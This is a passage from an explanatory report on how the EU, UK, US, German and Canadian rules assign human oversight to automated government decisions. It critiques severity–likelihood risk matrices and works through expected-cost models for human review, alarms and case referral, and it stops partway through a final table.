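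Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so for a system that issues debts, a supervisor who can cancel them before they take effect could be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police and border authorities.

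None of these duties applies yet. The original start date for the systems in Annex III was 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. On 29 June 2026, the Council adopted amendments that set new dates, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports a 16-month delay, which moves the start to December 2027.

Until then, the main EU-wide limit on replacing the caseworker is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorise exceptions with safeguards. As ActuIA explains, Article 22 still applies when a person signs off on a decision without real discretionary power. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina,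 2024) argues that both laws still fall short on the quality of human oversight.

The United Kingdom used to have nearly the same rule as Article 22. It replaced this with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. ("DUAA" is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change.)

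The new text, *Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may now take most significant decisions this way, but, as Chambers' *The new Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains, it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If Dana lived in Britain, a benefits agency could generally use HOOTL to set her debt without a caseworker, as long as she could get a person to review it afterwards. Police work has parallel rules in the Data Protection Act 2018.

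The UK kept the general ban for significant decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes health data, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. Without consent or a suitable legal basis, an agency would need meaningful human involvement to cut a disability benefit using medical records, but not to cut Dana's income support using wage records. Both claimants could lose the same amount and face eviction. It is reasonable to protect people from a particular use of sensitive information, but the rule is a poor guide to how much they stand to lose.

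Ministers can also redefine by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, as Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* points out. An agency could therefore come under the rules or fall outside them without changing anything its caseworkers do.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the US federal rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular system falls outside the definition.

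Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum doesn't define "suitable" as HITL or HOTL, so two agencies could run the same debt software under different tiers and both argue that they comply. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

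Category rules are harder to manipulate than Canada's score, because an agency that recovers benefit debts can't get off the EU's list by earning another mitigation point. But category rules are less specific about what the human must do. Canada's rule states who makes the final decision at Level III, while the EU and US rules leave agencies to work out what proportionate or suitable oversight means.

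### Legal discretion

Germany's general law on administrative procedure restricts full automation according to how much freedom the official has in making a decision, rather than the severity or likelihood of harm. Under section 35a, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a law permits it and the act involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An official has discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes, and a margin of judgement when they have some freedom in deciding whether a vague legal condition applies, such as whether a person is suitable for a post.

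This test can require a human for a small decision and allow full automation of a large one. Waiving a €20 fee for hardship may involve discretion, so a person has to decide. If a law allows it, a computer can issue a €20,000 charge set by a fixed formula, because applying the formula may involve no discretion. A matrix based only on severity and likelihood would usually require more human oversight for the €20,000 charge.

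The German test exists because a choice should belong to an accountable official, even if software would choose well. But it gives less protection against factual errors. Dana's debt is wrong because the wage record is misleading, and the software would make that mistake whether or not the law gave anyone discretion. Section 24 of the same law partly addresses this by requiring an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts the person provides that the automatic process would miss, such as Dana's explanation of her wages.

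German benefit cases usually fall under a separate social code. Its section 31a is looser, allowing full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. An agency using this test has to identify unusual cases before it can send them to an official, and software that misread Dana's wages might also fail to flag her case as unusual.

Canada and Germany both tie human involvement to whether a decision requires judgement. Canada's directive excludes some software that does not replace human judgement, while Germany allows full automation only where a decision involves no discretion.

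### Automating approvals and leaving refusals to officers

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the immigration department, varies human involvement according to a decision's outcome. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools for automated decision-making. Seven can approve part of a routine application, usually the applicant's eligibility, before an officer completes the assessment and makes the final decision. The other two can give final approval to some applications for electronic travel authorisations and for emergency travel from Ukraine.

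Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lists no tool that refuses an application. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for work permits refers to "Positive Eligibility Determinations" in the project's title. In a system like this, an application that the software can't approve goes to an officer instead of being refused automatically.

The arrangement makes sense because the two kinds of mistake affect different people. An applicant who is wrongly refused could lose a job or be kept apart from a partner, while a wrongful approval usually helps the applicant and any harm falls on the immigration system or the public. An officer can still catch many of these mistakes, because most of the tools don't make the final decision.

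A matrix can represent this difference if the organisation rates approvals and refusals separately. If the organisation gives the whole system one rating, it may either require officers to approve thousands of easy applications or let software refuse people. Dana's agency could likewise let the software clear claimants whose wages match their declarations and have a caseworker decide every proposed debt.

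Applicants whom the software doesn't approve can still lose out. They may wait longer, and an officer who knows that the software didn't approve an application might view it with more suspicion. If the software is worse at recognising routine applications from some groups, those groups get slower decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on whether being left out of a tool's use could harm anyone, which would help a department consider these effects.

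IRCC's practice is not a general Canadian rule. The directive allows a system at Level I or II to refuse people without direct human involvement. From Level III, an officer must make the decision. Above Level I, a department must also explain to the client any decision that denies a benefit or service.

### How much the rules depend on likelihood

These rules use likelihood much less than the matrices in the previous section:

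| Rule | What triggers closer human involvement | Where likelihood enters |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A score of 51% or more | Indirectly, through questions about data, algorithms and safeguards |
| EU AI Act | A place on the high-risk list | The Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, and developers assess it after classification |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision that uses special category data | No rating of likelihood |
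| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | In the testing and monitoring that follow classification |
| Germany's section 35a | Discretion, a margin of judgement, or no law permitting automation | No rating of likelihood |

Canada's questionnaire comes closest to rating likelihood, because some of its questions cover things that make mistakes more common, such as biases in the training data or data that don't represent the people the system serves. But no question requires an error rate. The 2025 revision also moved away from the language of probability by having assessors choose what the effects on people's rights "may be" instead of what they "will likely be".

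Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for unemployment insurance. Staff may have to recalculate a benefit when they receive new information about a claim, which creates about 300,000 pieces of work in a normal year. The model predicts whether each older recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close those with no predicted change and give officers more time for the rest.

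The model's raw assessment score of 30 put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. The department reported that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, but it gave this figure in a written explanation that earns no points, so the figure did not affect the level.

It is also unclear what the 90% measures, which an assessor would need to know to rate the likelihood of harm. If it means nine in ten of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged, then closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. If it means the model finds nine in ten of the claims that are truly unchanged, the number of wrongly closed claims could be much higher or lower.

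The department identified the worst case as closing a claim that should have led to a higher benefit. It still rated the effect on people's finances as "little to no impact", which earned one point. Automating only favourable outcomes is harder than it sounds because closing a file involves no refusal but can still deprive claimants of money they were owed, and they may never find out. Officers check a random sample of claims with no predicted change. They also recalculate a claim if the person asks, which mainly helps people who already suspect a mistake.

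When errors are likely, a government can decide not to use a system instead of adding human involvement. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) advises against deploying an automated decision-making system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. Under a matrix, the agency might assign a caseworker to Dana's software because one flag in twenty is wrong. Under the EDPS's approach, the agency would first have to decide whether a hundred false debts a month meant that the software wasn't ready to use.

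## Whether a severity–likelihood matrix ranks risks correctly

Using a matrix to assign oversight only works if the matrix rates larger risks above smaller ones. The usual measure of a risk's size is its expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. For example, a 10% chance of a mistake that would cost someone €1,000 has an expected loss of €100.

### Two risks on a two-by-two grid

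Suppose an agency scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 means €10,000 of harm. It rates a risk high if both scores are above 0.5, low if both are below 0.5, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 (€4,275) | Medium |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 (€3,025) | High |

Risk A has an expected loss about 40% larger than B's, yet B gets the higher rating because it is just above both cutoffs. Under ASEAN's rule, B would call for HITL, while the agency could choose HOTL, which is weaker oversight, for A.

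The grid records only which side of each line a risk falls on. A low rating covers expected losses from 0 to 0.25, a high rating covers 0.25 to 1, and a medium rating covers anything from 0 to 0.5. The ratings are certain to order a pair of risks correctly only when one is rated low and the other high, which happens for one pair in eight if risks are spread evenly over the grid. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method, puts the share of pairs that typical matrices are certain to order correctly at less than 10%.

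Cox calls this loss of information "range compression". *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) gives an extreme example from oil drilling. The top category in one matrix starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss gets the same score as a $50 billion one.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox worked out what a matrix must do, at a minimum, to agree with expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his conditions, with green for the lowest rating, red for the highest and yellow for those between:

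- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk that gradually becomes both likelier and more severe cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** a cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The reverse holds for green.

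No two-by-two grid can meet the second condition. If a risk's likelihood and severity both rise from 0.49 to 0.51, its expected loss rises only from 0.24 to 0.26, but its rating jumps from low to high. On ASEAN's grid, that jump could move the risk from human-out-of-the-loop to human-in-the-loop oversight.

The first condition rules out red anywhere in the row for the least likely harms. That row includes harms with almost no chance of happening, so even a very severe one can have a smaller expected loss than something in the green corner. The same reasoning applies to the column for the least severe harms. Together, the three conditions leave only one way to colour a three-by-three grid:

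| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low likelihood** | Green | Green | Green |

This is a problem for anyone setting oversight, because the death register's rare but severe mistakes would be rated green, the same as an unnecessary reminder. Australia's grid departs from Cox's pattern by never rating a severe harm low. A government may have good reason to give disasters more weight than their expected loss alone would justify, but its matrix then no longer ranks risks by expected loss.

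### Multiplying the scores

Many organisations number the rows and columns of a matrix and multiply the two numbers to get a risk score. Thomas and colleagues show that the ranking can depend on whether the highest number stands for the worst outcome or the mildest. They took three drilling risks from an industry article and scored them both ways on a six-by-six matrix. The expected losses here use their middle estimates of cost:

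| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 20 (ranks first) | 6 (ranks second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 15 (ranks second) | 8 (ranks third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 12 (ranks third) | 5 (ranks first) |

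The blowout has by far the largest expected loss, but it ranks last under the more common scoring direction because the scores only give an order. A cost score of 6 is one step above 5, even though the blowout costs four times as much as the well-control problem.

Thomas and colleagues also reviewed 30 petroleum-engineering papers that recommended matrices as best practice and found that every one broke at least one of Cox's rules. Five of the 30 used the less common scoring direction. These papers are weak evidence of how often government matrices have the same faults, but they show that professionals can publish such matrices without noticing the faults.

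### When the worst harms are the rarest

A matrix does worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, which uses the two-by-two grid and assumes that likelihood and severity always add up to the same number. With a total of 0.75, three of the possible risks are:

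| Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

In this example, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. Someone who used the ratings to pick the larger of a low risk and a medium risk would always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. This is why Cox says matrices can be "worse than useless".

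Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation between severity and likelihood to be common, because organisations have already worked to make their most serious hazards rare. A benefits agency's decisions could easily follow the same pattern if it often sends unnecessary reminders but lists very few living people as dead.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Although likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the matrix put the real infections in the right order. Epstein–Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and no infection rated low exceeded 3. But the low rating covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. They could produce a reversed ranking only by adding artificial data points based on a curve fitted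 to the real ones.

The researchers concluded that Cox's problem is real but had limited effect here. This is only mildly reassuring, because no infection was rated high or very high and the researchers assigned the severity scores themselves.

### One decision or a million

A risk can look small for one decision but large for the whole system, as with the hundred false debts a month in Dana's agency. Suppose software makes a million decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs someone $500. Each decision looks low-risk because its expected loss is $5, but the whole system makes about 10,000 errors a year, which cost people $5 million.

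A severity–likelihood matrix provides no way to determine how many low risks add up to a medium one. The international standard on risk assessment, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, lists this among the method's limitations.

Rating the whole system has its own problems. An agency could divide the software into ten regional systems, each causing $500,000 of harm, and get a lower rating for each. A single eviction might also barely count, as on Australia's scale. It therefore makes sense to rate both the harm to one person, which helps show what protection each decision needs, and the total harm, which helps show whether the system is fit to run at all. Whether a human check is worth its cost depends on how many errors the reviewer would catch.

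Even the total leaves out whether errors happen together. Compare two systems that each make a million decisions a year:

- **Scattered errors:** each decision has its own 1% chance of being wrong. Nearly every year brings between 9,700 and 10,300 errors, costing about $5 million.
- **A shared fault:** in 99 years out of 100 there are no errors, but in the other year a faulty rule makes every decision wrong, costing $500 million.

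Under either system, each person faces a 1% chance of an error and the expected loss is $5 million a year. But an appeals office that can handle 10,000 complaints may be overwhelmed by a million. Refunds would then take much longer, so the harm would no longer be quick to reverse.

The two systems also need different oversight. Someone has to check individual files to find scattered errors, but a supervisor might recognise a shared fault from a handful of files and pause the whole run. Software is particularly prone to shared faults because it applies the same rule to everyone, while a hundred caseworkers would make more varied mistakes. An agency should therefore estimate the harm in a very bad year as well as in an average one.

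Correlation is also a problem when an agency works down a ranked list of risks until its money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that this approach can miss the most beneficial set of measures when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. For example, an agency's two highest-ranked risks might both come from the same unreliable wage data. It could hire reviewers for each system and never consider correcting the data, which would reduce both risks.

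### Whether people give the same ratings

Most assessors choose between words such as "unlikely" and "possible" rather than the exact likelihoods and severities used so far. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and co-workers in which participants interpreted "very likely" as probabilities from 0.43 to 0.99, although the guidelines defined it as a probability above 0.9. In the petroleum papers, "frequent" meant more than once a year in one matrix and more than once in ten years in another.

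People may also avoid the ends of a scale. In six of the papers that gave enough detail, 83% of likelihood scores and 52% of severity scores were in the middle categories. This is weak evidence of bias. An even spread on a five-point scale would put 60% of scores in the middle three categories, so the severity scores don't look unusually central. Many of the middling likelihood scores may also have been accurate.

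Severity is hard to score even when everyone agrees on the facts, because a €600 debt can be a brief nuisance for most people but lead to eviction for a few. An assessor who rates the typical result would call the severity low, while one who rates the worst would call it high. Cox points out that two users can therefore give opposite ratings to the same risk.

Readers can also misunderstand a finished matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, using imaginary flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.60 of 18 comparison questions correctly on average, while those who read a short text answered 7.21. The difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

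The second experiment changed the labels on the scales. Each category represented a risk five times larger than the one before, but some participants saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The second set of labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. Agencies could easily make this improvement, although it helps people read ratings without making the ratings more accurate.

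### Recent tests of people rating AI

None of the recent studies of AI compares the matrix cells that a large group of officials choose for the same government system. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to use the same scoring guide to rate the safety and quality of 360 AI replies to people describing mental health problems. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most on replies about suicide and self-harm.

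Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their scores by their different views of good care, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Averaging the scores would hide that disagreement. There were only three raters, but a gap that large could easily move a risk into another row of a matrix.

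Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 broad AI risks. The experts saw each other's ratings and reasons over three rounds and could revise their own. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of choosing one level. They disagreed most about how much probability to give the extreme outcomes, which is a problem for a matrix because those outcomes usually call for the strictest oversight.

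The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a typical rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a typical rating of "moderately vulnerable". People may therefore agree about the obvious cases but disagree about the middle ones, where the boundaries between a matrix's categories fall. The researchers' severity scale also had no category for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" financial losses stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion.

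Replacing scores with legal categories doesn't remove the need for judgement. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a large company who used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. Of the 67 who used the final version on their own, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. In the earlier, observed sessions, some people misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse instead of intended use. The study did not measure how often two people would classify the same system differently.

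Assessors who use a precise scale can agree closely and still be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three AI models used a tightly defined scale to rate the harm done by AI agents. Their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But all three rated every level 6 incident as level 4, because they considered the worst single action and missed how a later step made it worse. An agency that checked only whether its assessors agreed would miss this kind of mistake.

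### Optimism and the incentive to deploy

The people who rate a system often want to use it. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that teams underestimate risks partly through optimism bias, the tendency to expect good outcomes, and partly because a high rating can delay a launch or require more spending on safeguards. For example, a benefits agency manager who has promised savings by April has a reason to rate false debts "unlikely". An early low estimate can also keep later ones low.

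Murphy and Matthews support this plausible claim with cases of AI failure and earlier research on human judgement. They don't compare AI teams' ratings with what later happened, so the size of the bias in AI deployment remains unknown. Its direction may also depend on who rates the risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that their risk specialists may have been more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

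Murphy and Matthews propose replacing overall guesses with 64 factors that an assessor can check, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias and how often similar incidents have happened. These are harder to slant than a general impression, but someone still has to decide how many points to give each factor.

Canada's questionnaire already asks many specific questions, but the results still vary. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed two officials who oversee the questionnaire. They said that assessments had improved, and were better when legal and subject specialists worked on them with technical staff. IT departments had often completed the earlier ones. An agency could also have someone outside the project approve the ratings, which would address the incentive directly.

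### What the defence of matrices answers

Supporters value matrices partly for the discussion they prompt. The risk consultant Talbot (2018) says that this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and focused on the highest priorities. Matrices also need little data. Even the highly critical *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges that people favour them when they have few figures or none.

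In Dana's agency, a workshop might prompt a caseworker to mention that people with irregular shifts often get false flags. That would be useful whichever cell of the matrix the group chose. But if a rule then assigns an oversight tier based on the cell, Dana's treatment depends on the rating, which can still be wrong after a good discussion.

When practitioners told Bratvold that matrices were good communication tools, he replied that using them means "having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. The evidence better supports the more moderate view of Vatanpour and colleagues that a matrix should inform a decision but not drive it.

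In a later reply to critics, Talbot objects that they test badly designed matrices and vaguely described risks, including the drilling example. This is a fair answer to some of the criticism, since clear definitions would reduce disagreement over words like "frequent", and an organisation can avoid multiplying row numbers. But the problem with risks A and B remains, because their likelihoods and severities were exact.

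A matrix that meets Cox's conditions does better with A and B, but not with every pair. This table compares the two-by-two grid with the three-by-three one, cut at one-third and two-thirds, and adds two more risks:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Two-by-two rating | Three-by-three rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium | Yellow |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High | Yellow |
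| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 | Medium | Green |
| D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 | Low | Yellow |

The new grid rates A and B equally instead of ranking them in the wrong order. It also correctly orders the three negatively correlated risks from earlier. But it wrongly ranks C below D, which the cruder grid orders correctly. Cox's conditions guarantee only that red risks are larger than green ones. They don't guarantee how yellow risks compare with either.

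Risk C has a 30% chance of causing nearly the worst harm on the scale, which would worry most people, yet it gets the lowest rating. An agency that used this grid to choose oversight would need a separate rule for severe harms, such as never allowing human-out-of-the-loop operation for them.

Once an agency knows its error rate and how severe the harm from an error is, it can calculate the expected harm directly, and converting the figures into "high" and "low" only loses information. Before launch, it may not know either figure. It could estimate the error rate by running the software alongside its existing process, as DBS did with its money-laundering alerts. Severity takes longer to measure, because someone has to find out what happened to the people who received wrong decisions.

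## When human review reduces expected harm

An agency deciding whether to hire a reviewer needs to know more than the expected harm from unchecked software. Reviewers take time, miss some errors and overturn some correct decisions, so the delay and new errors from a review can outweigh the harm it prevents.

### Comparing HITL with HOOTL

Here are invented figures for one kind of decision:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
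|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI's decision is wrong | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if a wrong decision stands | $5,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | $20 |
| d | Detection rate, the share of wrong decisions the reviewer notices and corrects | 0.5 or 0.2 |
| f | Share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils | 0.01 |
| M | Loss from each spoiled decision | $1,000 |

A reviewer spoils a correct decision by, for example, refusing a benefit that the software had rightly granted.

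Under HOOTL, the expected cost of a case is p × L, or $100. Under HITL, the agency pays for every review, the errors that the reviewer misses still do harm, and the spoiled decisions add some more:

HITL cost = c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × M

Review pays when this comes to less than p × L, which simplifies to:

**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M**

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the harm the reviewer causes.

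| Expected cost per case | HOOTL | HITL, d = 0.5 | HITL, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Wrong decisions that stand | $100 | $50.00 | $80.00 |
| Spoiled decisions | $0 | $9.80 | $9.80 |
| **Total** | **$100** | **$79.80** | **$109.80** |

With these figures, the reviewer has to catch about 30% of errors to be worth having. A reviewer who approves everything without looking costs $120 a case, because the agency pays for the reviews and all the errors still get through.

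Likelihood (p) and severity (L) are the same in all three columns, so a matrix would put all three in the same cell, even though only the better reviewer is worth hiring. Ranking risks more accurately wouldn't fix this, because the matrix omits the detection rate and the decisions that review spoils.

The override rate is a poor substitute for the detection rate here. The better reviewer overrides 1.98% of decisions and the worse one 1.38%, a difference a manager could easily miss. About half of the better reviewer's overrides are mistakes, compared with about 70% of the worse reviewer's.

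Human review can also stop being worth its cost as software improves. If the error rate fell from 2% to 1%, the reviewer who catches half of the errors would prevent $25 of harm per case at a cost of $29.90.

### Adding an alarm

Now suppose the agency uses HOTL. Decisions go ahead after a short delay, but an alarm flags suspicious ones for a supervisor, who can cancel them. The alarm flags 70% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, or 6.3% of all cases. If the supervisor catches half of the flagged errors, the expected cost is:

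- **Reviews:** 6.3% of $20, or $1.26.
- **Wrong decisions that stand:** $65. Of this, $30 comes from errors the alarm never flags and $35 from flagged errors the supervisor lets through.
- **Spoiled decisions:** $0.49.

The total is $66.75, which is better than HITL with an equally good reviewer. Because of the alarm, 22% of the decisions the supervisor checks are wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions.

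| Detection rate | HITL | HOTL with alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $109.80 | $87.75 |
| 0.5 | $79.80 | $66.75 |
| 1.0 | $29.80 | $31.75 |

HITL is cheaper only if reviewers catch more than about 94% of errors. But this comparison assumes that the alarm costs nothing and that the supervisor reviews every flag before the decision takes effect. If flags pile up over a holiday, the flagged errors take effect unreviewed. The agency could avoid this by holding flagged cases until someone approves them, which would make those cases HITL and leave the rest as HOOTL.

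A similar design might work in a real benefits programme. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on US food assistance before payment. The roles differ in that caseworkers make the decisions and an AI flags possible mistakes for an experienced reviewer. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check.

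States must start paying part of the benefits when their payment error rate reaches 6%. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above that rate, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, and adding a statistical risk score raised this to 26. The risk score alone brought 25 below 6%, but at about seven times the review cost in the median jurisdiction where both methods worked. AI flags did not bring Massachusetts below 6% because many errors there, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned, don't show up in the file. These results depend on assumed detection rates, and Chohlas-Wood describes the AI's ability to find these errors as largely unproven.

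### Why catching more errors can make review worse

When reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, they also tend to spoil more of its correct decisions. Signal detection theory explains why by distinguishing between a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell errors from correct decisions) and their criterion (how much evidence they want before they act). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI tool can shift even experts' criterion without changing overall accuracy.

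Suppose a manager tells the reviewer who catches half of the errors to be more suspicious. The reviewer now catches 80%, but is no better at telling right from wrong. In the standard version of the theory, where the evidence for each kind of case follows a bell curve of the same width, this reviewer would also spoil about 7% of correct decisions, up from 1%. HITL would then cost about $107 a case, more than having no reviewer. There are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a small increase in the share of correct decisions spoiled does a lot of harm.

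Better evidence helps a reviewer more than extra suspicion does. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model how much a person's information overlaps with the AI's. People can make worse decisions when they treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information even though both rely on the same evidence. For example, a caseworker who checks Dana's debt against the same wage record the software used may think the record confirms the debt. Dana's payslips would give the caseworker new information.

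### Choosing which cases to refer

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a similar expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. The HITL formula adds the cost of a review and assumes that the person checks the machine instead of replacing it.

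The same reasoning can apply to single cases. In the standard cost–loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies to AI answers, a system refers a case to a reviewer when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. With the figures above, that threshold is $20 / $5,000, or 0.4%. But this assumes that the reviewer fixes every fault and never spoils a correct answer. The threshold is 1.2% for the reviewer who catches half of the errors and 3% for the one who catches a fifth. The software's error rate is 2%, so only the first reviewer is worth hiring.

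*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents, and accounts for the errors that remain after review. It concludes that a single confidence threshold generally won't suit fields that differ in their stakes, review costs and reviewers.

The classic rule for referring uncertain cases comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the loss from a referral is a fraction c of the loss from an error, the machine should decide a case only when its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the machine decides cases when its confidence is above 80% and refers the rest.

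*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the machine has the exact probabilities, which it never does in practice. The 2020 paper partly answers this, because the machine only has to place a case on the correct side of the cutoff. With an 80% cutoff, the decision is the same whether confidence is 88% or 96%. This helps less when errors are much worse than referrals. A referral cost of 0.4% puts the cutoff at 99.6%, and few systems can reliably tell 99.5% from 99.7%.

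Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, regardless of how accurate the reviewer is. Newer "learning to defer" methods also train the system to estimate the reviewer's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the basic form, in which the system refers a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right.

A rule based only on accuracy can undervalue review. With the reviewer who catches half of the errors, 1.98% of final decisions are wrong, compared with 2% for the software alone. The review is worthwhile only because missing an error does five times as much harm as spoiling a correct decision. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes the price of a review and the consequences of each kind of reviewer error. If the agency can do only a limited number of reviews, the paper's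 rule picks the cases with the largest expected savings and stops when another review would save nothing.

Two complications make these rules harder to apply:

- **Reviewers change during the day.** Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right, but they tested it on simulated experts. It also needs someone to verify decisions quickly, which a benefits agency often can't do.
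- **Reviewers have limited time.** *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of a referral as depending on how busy the experts are. When caseworkers have a long backlog, referring one more case delays others, so a $20 review can cost much more than $20.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested selective referral with members of the public who judged whether statements were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024.

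| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
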